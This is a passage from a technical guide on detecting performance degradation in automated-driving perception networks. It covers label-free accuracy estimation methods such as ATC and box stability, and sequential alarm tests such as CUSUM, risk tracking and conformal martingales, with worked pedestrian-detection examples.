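| Many cars with one software version, at many places | A change in the software |
| Many cars at many places, but only at night | Weak performance of the network at night |

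### Errors shared by all sources

If the camera and lidar networks miss the same objects, recall can fall with little change in the contradiction rate. Shared misses can also hide a fall in recall when a team uses automatic labels. If both networks start to miss the same 30 additional pedestrians per 1,000, the contradiction rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%.

Dense fog can cause such shared misses because it weakens both the camera image and the lidar echoes. Both networks may report an empty road, so the monitor finds no contradiction. Radar penetrates fog much better, but a pedestrian reflects it weakly and can be hard to separate from a parked car nearby. The team should therefore also record how many pedestrians each network finds and at what distances. If these distances shrink for the camera and lidar at the same time, agreement between the two is no longer good evidence that they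 are working well.

Cars with only one kind of sensor, such as Tesla's camera-only models, can still compare successive frames and overlapping cameras. But darkness affects every frame and every camera, so a pedestrian in dark clothes may not appear in any of them. To measure such misses, a manufacturer can fit a lidar to a few otherwise identical cars and calculate the contradiction rate on those cars. This tests the network that the whole fleet shares, but it does not reveal a scratched lens on another car.

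## Estimating accuracy without labels

Contradictions between sensors can reveal errors, but they don't give a performance figure such as accuracy, precision or mAP. Other methods try to estimate one from a batch of unlabelled recordings. Every such method depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, and unlabelled recordings alone cannot confirm it.

### Why no method works in every case

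Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs of road signs and gets 980 right, including all 100 of one sign. The road authority then gives that sign a new meaning. The next 1,000 photographs look just like the first, so the network produces the same outputs with the same confidences, but now only 880 are right. A method that uses only the photographs and the network must give the same accuracy estimate before and after the change. Since the true accuracies are 0.98 and 0.88, the estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the cases.

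Collecting more unlabelled images would not help determine a network's accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that unlabelled data can reveal the distribution of the inputs to any precision and still leave the correct labels unknown. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if P(Y|X) for that data can be determined too. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

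If a team knows that the shift is pure covariate shift or pure label shift, and knows which, it can reweight its labelled release data to match the new data and calculate the accuracy. For example, a network might label image crops as pedestrian or background. At release, half of the crops show a pedestrian. An upright shape appears in 90% of the pedestrian crops and 20% of the background crops, and the network labels every upright shape as a pedestrian, so its accuracy is 0.85. Later, the share of crops with an upright shape rises from 55% to 76%. Either kind of shift could produce these same unlabelled crops. If the share rose because 80% of the crops now show pedestrians (label shift), accuracy has risen to 0.88. If crops with and without an upright shape are each as likely as before to show a pedestrian (covariate shift), accuracy has fallen to 0.835.

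Reweighting can even estimate recall. The two earlier explanations for a fall in recall to 0.92 show when the estimate is right, assuming 1,000 real pedestrians and no false detections. If the fleet drives more at night, the detector finds 576 pedestrians by day and 344 at night. Dividing these counts by the release recalls of 0.96 and 0.86 gives 600 and 400 real pedestrians, and the correct overall recall of 0.92. If the detector has instead become worse at night, it finds 864 by day and 56 at night. The same calculation then gives 900 and 65 real pedestrians and a recall of 0.95, which is too high because, without labels, a pedestrian the detector missed can't be distinguished from one who was never there.

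### Average thresholded confidence

If a network is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Calibration usually gets worse under a shift, so Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works even if the confidences are too high or too low:

1. Run the network on labelled release data and find the share of wrong outputs.
2. Choose a threshold so that the same share of outputs has a score below it. The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy.
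3. In service, use the share of outputs below this threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, if 50 of 1,000 labelled detections are wrong, the threshold is the score below which 5% of the detections fall, say 0.61. If 8% of detections in service score below 0.61, the estimated precision is 92%.

The estimate is correct as long as the number of wrong detections above the threshold equals the number of correct ones below it. Step 2 guarantees this balance at release, but it may not hold in service. For example, if a new advertising campaign covers the city in life-size pictures of people, the detector may produce many confident false detections, and the estimate will be too high.

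ATC also ignores missed objects. Suppose that at release the detector found 950 of 1,000 pedestrians and made 50 false detections, so recall and precision were both 95%. Later, 30 correct detections that already scored below 0.61 drop below the operating threshold and disappear. Only 20 of the remaining 970 detections score below 0.61, so estimated precision rises to 97.9%, although true precision has fallen to 94.8% and recall to 92%.

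Garg and colleagues report that ATC estimated the accuracy of image and text classifiers two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. They also prove that it must fail on some shifts.

### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in average confidence instead of its level:

estimated accuracy = accuracy at release − (mean confidence at release − mean confidence now)

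If accuracy at release was 0.95 and mean confidence has fallen from 0.97 to 0.94, the estimate is 0.92. This assumes that the network is still overconfident by 0.02. Overconfidence often grows under a shift, which makes the estimate too high. A second version therefore uses labelled datasets with known shifts to fit a regression line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence.

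Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on artificially corrupted photographs and tested it on naturally different images, such as video frames and sketches. The average error was 5.0 percentage points with the line and 7.2 without it. Using average confidence alone gave an error of 9.2 points, and assuming no change in accuracy gave an error of 23. Teams also use maximum mean discrepancy to test for shift, and a line fitted to it in the same way gave an error of 10 points.

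Results were more favourable on other artificial corruptions, where a distance between feature distributions did as well as the difference of confidences, with an error of 3.9 points for both. A team that tests its estimator only on artificial corruptions may therefore choose a method that fails on real shifts. For two of the eight corruptions, both kinds of blur, the difference of confidences did worse than average confidence, which is a reason for caution with dirty lenses.

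The largest error, 38.9 points, was on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool a classifier. That error was 29.3 points when the line was based on natural shifts instead of artificial ones.

### Agreement between several networks

If a team has several networks for the same task, it can count how often two of them give the same answer, which requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many pairs of image classifiers on familiar and on shifted data. On most datasets, the pairs' agreement followed a straight line:

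Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on release data) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, for example 0.95 into 1.645. Where such a line existed, the networks' accuracies followed nearly the same line. The team can therefore fit *a* and *b* without labels and apply them to the accuracy measured at release. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.1, an accuracy of 0.95 at release gives 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.1 = 1.38, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 0.92.

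A refined version also uses the monitored network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks. The table gives the average error of this and the other methods in percentage points.

| Test data | Agreement | ATC | Difference of confidences | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected like the old ones (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
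| Artificial snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Tissue samples | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The satellite images are the closest to the problem of ageing, because *WILDS* splits them by year. The relation is much weaker in the last two rows, where the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement for tissue samples and 42% for wildlife cameras, compared with at least 97% in the other rows. A poor fit is a useful warning, and the other methods in the table have no equivalent.

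A good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On another set of new photographs, CIFAR-10.2, the line explained over 99% of the variation in agreement, but the estimate was still wrong by 3.9 points. And if a road sign changes its meaning, the networks still agree as much as before, so the agreement line stays the same while their accuracy falls.

The networks must also differ enough from one another. Many current networks start from the same large pretrained model and receive only brief further training, which can leave them too similar. In tests, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that giving each network's final layer different random starting weights was the only reliable way to restore the relation among such networks. Combining networks that started from different pretrained models could also work.

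Baek and colleagues used 50 or more networks per dataset, but they also tried using versions of a single network saved during training. Their accuracy estimates were then off by 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets, so a team may not need to train dozens of networks. The larger obstacle is that their image tests depend on each image having one answer. For detectors, a team would have to define agreement between two lists of boxes, and a pedestrian missed by every detector would not lower that agreement.

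### Box stability under feature dropout

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, developed a method specifically for detectors. It relies on the observation that a detector's boxes move more under small disturbances when the detector is doing badly:

1. Run the detector on an image as usual.
2. Run it again with a random share of its internal features set to zero (15% for the main vehicle detector).
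3. Match the boxes from the two runs and measure how much they overlap.
4. Average the overlap over all images in the batch.
5. Use a regression line to convert this average into an estimate of mAP.

To fit the line, the researchers needed many labelled datasets with different mAP values. They took 250 images from each of ten vehicle datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and altered them with three randomly chosen operations, such as changing the brightness or colour temperature or rotating the image. They did this 50 times per dataset. They fitted the line on the altered images from nine datasets and tested it on the unaltered images from the tenth. The test therefore covered a real change of place and camera, but not a change over time.

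Box stability estimated mAP for vehicles with an average error of 2.25 points. According to the published values, guessing that each dataset's mAP equals the average of the other nine would give about twice that error, 5.0 points. ATC, adapted to detectors, had an error of 4.5 points, only slightly better than that guess.

For pedestrian detection across nine datasets, the average error was 3.29 points, compared with 5.8 for the guess. The error was 0.2 points on Cityscapes, but 5.2 on KITTI, where the true mAP was 13.3, and 6.3 on CityPersons, where it was 11.8. Yang and colleagues say the relation holds when mAP is above about 15 and may fail when it is very low, because a detector that misses most objects leaves too few boxes to compare. The score also needs a batch of at least about 50 images and correlates only weakly with accuracy on single images, so it suits a fleet monitor better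 than an on-vehicle one.

### Prediction consistency and reliability

A detector generates many overlapping candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box in each group and discards the others. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use the discarded candidates to calculate two scores, so the detector has to run only once.

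For the consistency score, the software draws one large box around all the candidates that overlap a final box, and measures how closely the two boxes match in area and centre. It gives most weight to final boxes with low confidence. A close match there suggests that the detector keeps returning to a place where there is no object, so a high score goes with a low mAP. The reliability score is, roughly, the share of candidates that have high confidence and overlap a confident final box. A high score goes with a high mAP. A regression then combines the two:

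estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

Yoo and colleagues fitted this formula once on images altered as in the box stability study and once on images with ten corruptions, including fog, snow, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. As before, they tested it on unaltered images from a dataset they had left out. The errors below are in mAP points, averaged over four detectors.

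| Objects | Images used for fitting | Consistency and reliability | Box stability | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Altered | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Vehicles | Corrupted | 5.7 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Pedestrians | Altered | 2.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Pedestrians | Corrupted | 4.3 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The new method did best in every row, but for vehicles, it was slightly worse than guessing the average mAP of the other datasets when its formula was fitted on corrupted images. That guess would have given an error of about 5.2 points. The method probably did worse because the corrupted sets had mAP values from nearly 0 to 40, while all the unaltered test sets lay between 25 and 45. Leaving out corrupted sets with an mAP below 5 reduced the method's error from 5.7 to 5.2.

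On the hardest tenth of the vehicle images, the error was 13.1 points with a single formula and 5.6 points with one fitted only on sets with very low mAP. But a team would have to know its detector was failing before it could choose the right formula.

Box stability also had larger errors in tests by Yoo and colleagues than in the original study. For the same type of detector and the same kind of altered images, its errors were 3.1 points for vehicles and 3.8 for pedestrians, compared with the original 2.25 and 3.29. Yoo and colleagues report that the published code differed from the paper's description and that they could not directly reproduce some of the experiments.

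Even the best estimates are off by about as much as the fall in the running example, where losing 3% of pedestrians lowers average precision by roughly 3 points. Both studies also average mAP over stricter matching rules than the half overlap used for recall in this example. With half overlap alone, Yang and colleagues' error for vehicles rose from 2.25 to 4.84 points. Comparing estimates from the same fleet month by month might work better, because a constant error would cancel out, but neither study tested this.

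### Newer work on driving data, lanes and radar

In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) modify each image in several ways and measure how well the detector's boxes agree across the versions. On KITTI and on the general photographs of Open Images, the score agreed with label-based measures in over 90% of cases. It is meant for monitoring and comparing detectors, so a team could use it to compare a deployed detector with its proposed successor, but it doesn't provide an mAP figure. However, a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every version of an image would still look consistent.

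Empty outputs are also a problem in lane detection. *LanePerf* (2025) adapts five methods from image classification to this task and adds one designed to handle frames in which the network finds no lanes. Its tests on OpenLane, a collection of driving images, cover changes of scene, weather and time of day.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method that uses the class proportions in the training data as a reference. The second method was less sensitive to changes in the detector's own mix of outputs, and most of its estimation errors were below 0.1. That may be enough to detect a collapse in performance, but it is too coarse to detect a change of 0.03. The training proportions also become a risky reference if the real mix of objects changes, for example when the number of cyclists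 doubles in summer.

### Choosing a method by its assumption

Before choosing a method, a team should ask which assumption is most plausible for the shift it expects.

| Method | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting slices | Performance within each slice is unchanged | Recall at night falls |
| ATC | Wrong outputs above the threshold balance correct ones below it | Confident false detections; weak detections that disappear |
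| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence is constant, or changes as in the datasets used for fitting | Confident errors on unfamiliar objects |
| Agreement between networks | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | All networks make the same new error |
| Box stability | Stability and mAP are related as in the datasets used for fitting | Most objects are missed |
| Consistency and reliability | The two scores and mAP are related as in the datasets used for fitting | mAP is far outside the range used for fitting |

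If a method needs a regression line, a manufacturer with labelled recordings from several years can fit the line to those recordings instead of to artificial corruptions. The line then reflects changes the fleet has encountered, although a new kind of change can still make it wrong.

### Checking an estimate with a small labelled sample

A few new labels can test the assumption directly. Suppose ATC estimates a precision of 0.92. The team draws 300 detections at random from the same period, has people label them, and finds that 264 are correct, a precision of 0.88. If the true precision were 0.92, the team would expect 276 correct detections, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, assuming the detections are independent. The observed count is 2.6 standard deviations below that, so ATC's estimate is probably too high.

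With so few labels, the team should correct the estimate by a single number rather than retrain the estimator. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates why with a case where the inputs stay the same but a fixed share of the labels changes at random. The classifier is then equally reliable for every input, and a small sample is enough to estimate its reliability. A flexible model retrained on the same sample may fit the random errors and become overconfident.

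The correction is the same difference estimator that can be used for automatic labels. If 92% of all detections in service lie above the ATC threshold, but 93% of the 300 in the sample do and the labels show that 88% of the 300 are correct, the corrected precision is 0.92 + (0.88 − 0.93) = 0.87. This estimate has less random error than one from the 300 labels alone only if the threshold separates correct detections from wrong ones reasonably well. In the release data, with 50 wrong detections out of 1,000, at least 27 of the 50 would have to lie below the threshold.

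Checking an estimate of precision on one batch takes as many labels as measuring the precision directly. Confirming a precision of 0.92 to within 0.02, for example, takes about 700 independent labeled detections. The estimator saves labels if the team can label one batch each quarter and rely on the corrected estimates for the weeks in between. The correction may not carry over to other conditions, so a sample from June cannot validate the estimates for December nights.

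To check an estimate of mAP or recall, the team has to label whole clips, as in an audit, not just a sample of detections.

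## Deciding when to raise an alarm

A fleet monitor produces a new figure every day or week, and each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the error rates of a single audit no longer apply.

### A weekly test over one year

Suppose the team labels 300 randomly chosen pedestrians a week. The detector missed 5% at release, so about 15 misses are normal. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 22 or more. If the detector has not changed and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

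1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

and the team should expect two or three.

Repeated checks increase the chance of error even when each check pools all the data since release. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas calculated a standard lower bound for an average, set to have a 10% chance of error. The bound had the intended error rate when they calculated it once, at a fixed sample size, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, more than 10% of runs soon had at least one error.

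The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 52, which raises the limit to 29 misses a week. This keeps the chance of a false alarm within 5% for the whole year. However, the higher limit also reduces the chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate to 8% in any one week, from 70% to 17%. The test is weak because it uses only one week's count at a time. Five weeks in a row with 25 misses would be strong evidence of degradation, but they would not raise an alarm.

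### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one observation to the next. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review this test and its successors. For a miss rate that may rise from 5% to 8%, each labelled pedestrian changes a score W:

- a miss adds ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470
- a hit subtracts 0.032, because ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032
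- if the result is below zero, W returns to zero

| Pedestrian | Result | Change | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | −0.032 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| 3 | Found | −0.032 | 0.438 |
| 4 | Found | −0.032 | 0.406 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.470 | 0.876 |
| 6 | Found | −0.032 | 0.844 |

At a miss rate of 5%, W falls by 0.007 per pedestrian on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 8%, it rises by 0.00808. Without the floor at zero, a good summer would build up a large negative score, which a bad autumn would first have to cancel.

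The test raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold *b*. With independent observations, the average number between false alarms is at least e^b. A guarantee of 100,000 pedestrians therefore needs *b* = ln 100,000 = 11.513, or about 11.5. The detection delay, the amount of data between the start of the degradation and the alarm, is roughly

11.513 / 0.00808 ≈ 1,425 pedestrians

At 300 labels a week, the alarm comes after nearly five weeks, and false alarms are at least 6.4 years apart on average.

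This guarantee is very cautious. By a standard approximation for yes-or-no data, the real average gap between false alarms is about 17 million pedestrians. With a threshold of about 6.4, the gap would be near 100,000 pedestrians and the delay only about 700. Halme and Koivunen note that simulation can find the threshold for a chosen average, and the team should run a simulation before relying on the lower threshold.

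The test detects a large rise in the miss rate sooner than a small one. With the threshold at 11.513, it needs about 3,760 pedestrians to raise an alarm if the miss rate rises to 7%, but only 635 if it rises to 10%. The guarantee assumes that the miss rate at release was exactly 5%. If it was actually 6%, the average time to an alarm drops to roughly 35,000 pedestrians, or a little over two years. With a tolerance of 0.02, such an alarm would be unnecessary.

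### Tracking the risk with labels

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas builds in both the tolerance and the uncertainty about performance at release. For the pedestrian detector, the risk is the miss rate:

1. From the labelled reference set, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk at release, with error probability δ₁.
2. As labels arrive from the fleet, keep updating a lower bound L on the current risk. Choose a type of bound that is correct at all times at once, with error probability δ₂.
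3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ₁ + δ₂, no matter how often the team checks. The loss must lie within a known range, and the observations must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing. Labels may arrive late and in batches.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, and the tolerated rise in its error rate was 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, although people would hardly notice that distortion. In a second experiment, a classifier of small photographs output a set of possible classes for each photograph, and the risk was the share of sets without the correct class. The tolerated rise in this share was 5 percentage points, and of three densities of artificial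 fog, only the densest consistently caused a larger rise.

These guarantees make the delay longer. With a tolerance of 0.02, the detector in the running example exceeds the limit of 0.07 by only 0.01. A bound calculated once, with an error probability of 2.5%, needs about 2,800 pedestrians to come within 0.01 of an observed rate of 0.08, and a bound that holds at every look needs more.

When the distribution drifts, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay the alarm far longer. If the detector's risk is 5% for a year and then rises to 8%, the average takes two more years to reach 7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to reduce this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. If a new test starts every week and each has an error probability of 0.01, false alarms are at least 100 weeks apart on average.

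Unlabelled data can shorten the delay a little. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* labels most images automatically and corrects the result with a few true labels, like the difference estimator for audits. In a test with increasingly noisy images, it received one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using the true labels alone. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the test.

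### Tracking the risk without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error on each input. The method uses labelled release data to choose a threshold that separates large estimated errors from small ones. After deployment, the test tracks the share of inputs whose estimated error is above this threshold. The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by error, which is easier than predicting the error itself.

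The control of false alarms assumes that the second model does not wrongly flag a larger share of inputs in service than it did at release. A flag is wrong when the detector handles the input well. New street lighting could break this assumption by making many images look difficult while the detector still finds everyone. Even if the assumption holds, the test can still miss a real loss. If the second model shares the detector's blind spots, the flagged share may stay the same while recall falls.

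Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, such as house prices and bicycle rentals. Their test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not strictly comparable, because each version had its own definition of a harmful shift, based on what it would have detected with true labels.

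The test detected only 48% of the harmful shifts among real differences between US states and years in census data, though 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of them. The method also worked on an image task with one label per photograph. A pedestrian detector would need a whole-frame monitor like those described earlier as the second model, and that monitor would have the same weakness under a shift.

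### Betting against an unchanged distribution

A third kind of test treats monitoring as a series of bets. For each new labelled input, a score measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The input's p-value is the share of scores, from the release data and the input itself, that are at least as high as its own, with ties split at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

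The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

1 + e × (p − 0.5)

where *e* is −1, 0 or 1, chosen before the monitor sees *p*. With *e* = −1, it bets on low p-values, so *p* = 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and *p* = 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1 and no strategy can expect a profit. The probability that the wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. Statisticians call the wealth a conformal test martingale.

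The standard version also raises an alarm over harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives more weight to release data that resemble the new inputs. If the fleet drives more at night, night images in the release data count for more, and the p-values stay evenly spread as long as the network performs as before on each kind of image. The monitor raises an alarm if the correct answers have changed, or if the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps distinguish these two cases.

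In a test on medical spending data, a harmless shift in the inputs set off the standard version but not the weighted one. On small photographs, the weighted version raised no alarm when fewer than half of the images were slightly brightened, but it did when 70% were strongly brightened.

Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and labels in three tabular datasets. With the probability of a false alarm limited to 1%, the weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas. When they instead set the average time between false alarms to 20,000 observations, a martingale-based test needed 102, 156 and 143, and a version of risk tracking needed 111, 154 and 193. The martingale approach therefore had a large advantage only when the probability of a false alarm was limited.

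The martingale has no tolerance threshold, so it can raise an alarm over a loss too small to matter, or over an improvement. The reweighting must also be accurate. A correction to the paper added the further condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Video frames violate this condition because each one resembles the one just before it.

### Frames from the same drive

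Correlated frames can trigger an alarm in any of these tests. If the team enters every frame into the CUSUM, one pedestrian missed in 25 consecutive frames (2.5 seconds at 10 frames per second) adds 11.75 to W, which is enough for an alarm.

The team should therefore count each pedestrian once and divide every score by the design effect, which roughly corrects for the correlation within clips. With the design effect of 2.9 from the audit example, the delay grows to about 4,100 pedestrians, or 14 weeks. Spreading the 300 weekly labels over 60 clips instead of 15 lowers the design effect to 1.4 and the delay to under seven weeks.

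For risk tracking, the team can treat each drive as one observation, whose loss is the share of the pedestrians on that drive that the detector missed. This loss lies between 0 and 1, as the method requires. The miss rate at release must be averaged over drives in the same way. For the martingale, the team can sample one pedestrian per drive and process each week's samples in random order.

### Returning seasons

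If night driving alone raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 8% every winter, as in the earlier example, a CUSUM with fixed scores will probably raise an alarm each time.

The remedy is to score each pedestrian against the miss rate at release for the same conditions. The rise from 5% to 8% multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.65. Applying the same factor to the miss rates by day and by night gives separate scores:

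| Condition | Miss rate at release | Miss rate to detect | A miss adds | A hit subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4% | 6.4% | 0.476 | 0.026 |
| Night | 14% | 21.2% | 0.415 | 0.087 |

More night driving alone no longer raises the score, but the team needs reference data for every season and may have to take the first winter's values from a back-test. The team should also keep tracking the unadjusted miss rate against the tolerance in the safety case, because pedestrians are at greater risk in winter whether or not the network has changed.

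### Several software releases at once

A new release usually reaches the fleet gradually. If the new release misses 8% of pedestrians, the old one misses 5%, and updated cars encounter a tenth of the pedestrians, the pooled miss rate is 5.3%. The CUSUM score rises on average only when the pooled miss rate exceeds 6.4%, which happens once updated cars encounter more than about 46% of the pedestrians.

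The team should therefore run a separate test for each release and set new reference figures whenever the network changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) demonstrates the need for new figures with language models whose outputs come with an error guarantee. After a switch to a smaller model, setting the limits on fresh data kept the miss rate at 0.089, below the target of 0.10, while reusing the old model's scores resulted in a miss rate of 0.154.

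Each new test also adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten releases and a 1% limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 10%. The team can cap this chance by setting a fixed total in advance and dividing it among the releases.

### Hundreds of slices

Suppose the team monitors 200 slices without human labels, for example by tracking how often camera and lidar disagree, and each slice contains 300 pedestrians a week. If each slice raised one false alarm per 100,000 pedestrians, the team would get a false alarm about every 12 days.

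One remedy is to raise every slice's threshold by ln 200 = 5.3. This restores the guarantee of 100,000 for all slices together and increases the delay only from 1,425 to about 2,080 pedestrians per slice.

The team could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that have not really changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this conflicts with the usual guarantee on the time between false alarms. If no slice has changed and the team stops at the first alarm, every slice it reports is a false discovery, even if that alarm comes after years.

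They therefore divide the error by the expected duration of monitoring. A team that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 100 weeks sets the level α to 0.1/100 = 0.001 per week. Each slice has an evidence value, such as e^W for a CUSUM updated weekly. The procedure reports the *k* slices with the most evidence, for the largest *k* at which each of them reaches

200 / (k × α)

A slice that worsens alone needs a value of 200,000, but if ten worsen together, each needs only 20,000. This suits changes that affect many slices at once, such as a new camera. Slices may overlap, as night and rain do, as long as the evidence for each slice remains valid when the team also uses data from the others.

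Slices also appear and disappear, for instance when the fleet enters a new city. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) offers procedures that control false discoveries when the set of slices changes. If the team only needs to know that something has changed, a test that pools evidence from all slices can raise an alarm sooner, and the team can then search for the cause.

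### A fast alarm or few false ones

Making the CUSUM's false alarms much rarer adds little detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed average time between false alarms. The table assumes 300 independent labelled pedestrians a week and a miss rate that rises from 5% to 8%.

| Guaranteed average between false alarms | Threshold | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pedestrians (3 weeks) | 6.9 | 855 pedestrians (2.9 weeks) |
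| 10,000 pedestrians (33 weeks) | 9.2 | 1,140 pedestrians (3.8 weeks) |
| 100,000 pedestrians (6.4 years) | 11.5 | 1,425 pedestrians (4.8 weeks) |
| 1,000,000 pedestrians (64 years) | 13.8 | 1,710 pedestrians (5.7 weeks) |

The extra delay still matters because the whole fleet keeps driving during it. If the fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians a day, a 0.03 fall in recall means 3,000 more misses a day. Moving from the second row to the last adds 13 days, or about 40,000 misses, though most would have no consequences. A false alarm may lead only to an additional audit.

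Adding labels helps more than lowering the threshold. With 600 labels a week and a threshold of 12.2, false alarms are still at least 6.4 years apart, and the detection delay falls from 4.8 weeks to 2.5.

Statistical methods can describe this trade-off, but people have to choose a point on it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent methods, including those of Amoukou and Prinster, for not connecting an alarm to any assessment or operational response. The people responsible for the safety case, who already set the tolerance, should also decide how long a delay is acceptable and how many false alarms the organisation can investigate properly. The monitoring team can then calculate the threshold and the number of labels needed. The team should not be able to raise the threshold on its own after a run of false alarms, because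 it has an interest in receiving fewer of them.

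## Testing the monitor itself

A calculated false alarm rate is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and a learned monitor may work only on data like its training data. A team therefore has to test the monitor on recordings for which it already knows whether and when the detector got worse.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Call a frame degraded if the detector performs worse in it than the safety case allows, for example because low sun hides the pedestrians. Two ratios describe how a monitor handles such frames:

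- detection rate = degraded frames with an alarm / all degraded frames
- false alarm rate = good frames with an alarm / all good frames

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a monitor can reach a detection rate of 100% by raising an alarm in every frame, and a false alarm rate of zero by never raising one.

The monitor checks so many frames that even a low false alarm rate can be intolerable. At 10 frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

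As with the rare camera faults described earlier, most alarms can be false when degradation is rare. Suppose 0.1% of frames are degraded and the monitor catches 90% of them. In one hour this gives

correct alarms = 36 × 0.9 ≈ 32

false alarms = 35,964 × 0.01 ≈ 360

share of alarms that are correct = 32 / (32 + 360) ≈ 8%

The table shows this share for other cases, always with a detection rate of 90%.

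| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour of good frames | Correct alarms if 0.1% of frames are degraded | If 1% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 8% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of degraded frames than ordinary driving, because labeling a thousand good frames for each degraded one is too much work. If half of the test frames were degraded, 99% of the alarms from the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would be correct. The team should recalculate this percentage using the proportion of degraded frames it expects on the road.

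Counting single frames can also mislead, because false alarms come in runs. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms then form about 36 episodes an hour, averaging ten frames each. A common remedy is to warn the driver only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this rule would produce about one false warning every 28 hours. With these runs, about 29 of the 36 episodes each hour last at least three frames and trigger a warning.

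Degraded frames come in runs. At 10 frames per second, 36 degraded frames in an hour may all come from one 3.6-second stretch of glare. A monitor that reacts a third of a second late to every stretch catches about 90% of the frames, and so does one that misses every tenth stretch entirely. The second is much more dangerous, so the team should count the episodes a monitor detects as well as the frames.

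### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Both ratios depend on the alarm threshold. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it only measures how often a degraded frame scores higher than a good one. It is convenient for comparing designs, but it gives false alarm rates too high for use in a car as much weight as acceptable ones.

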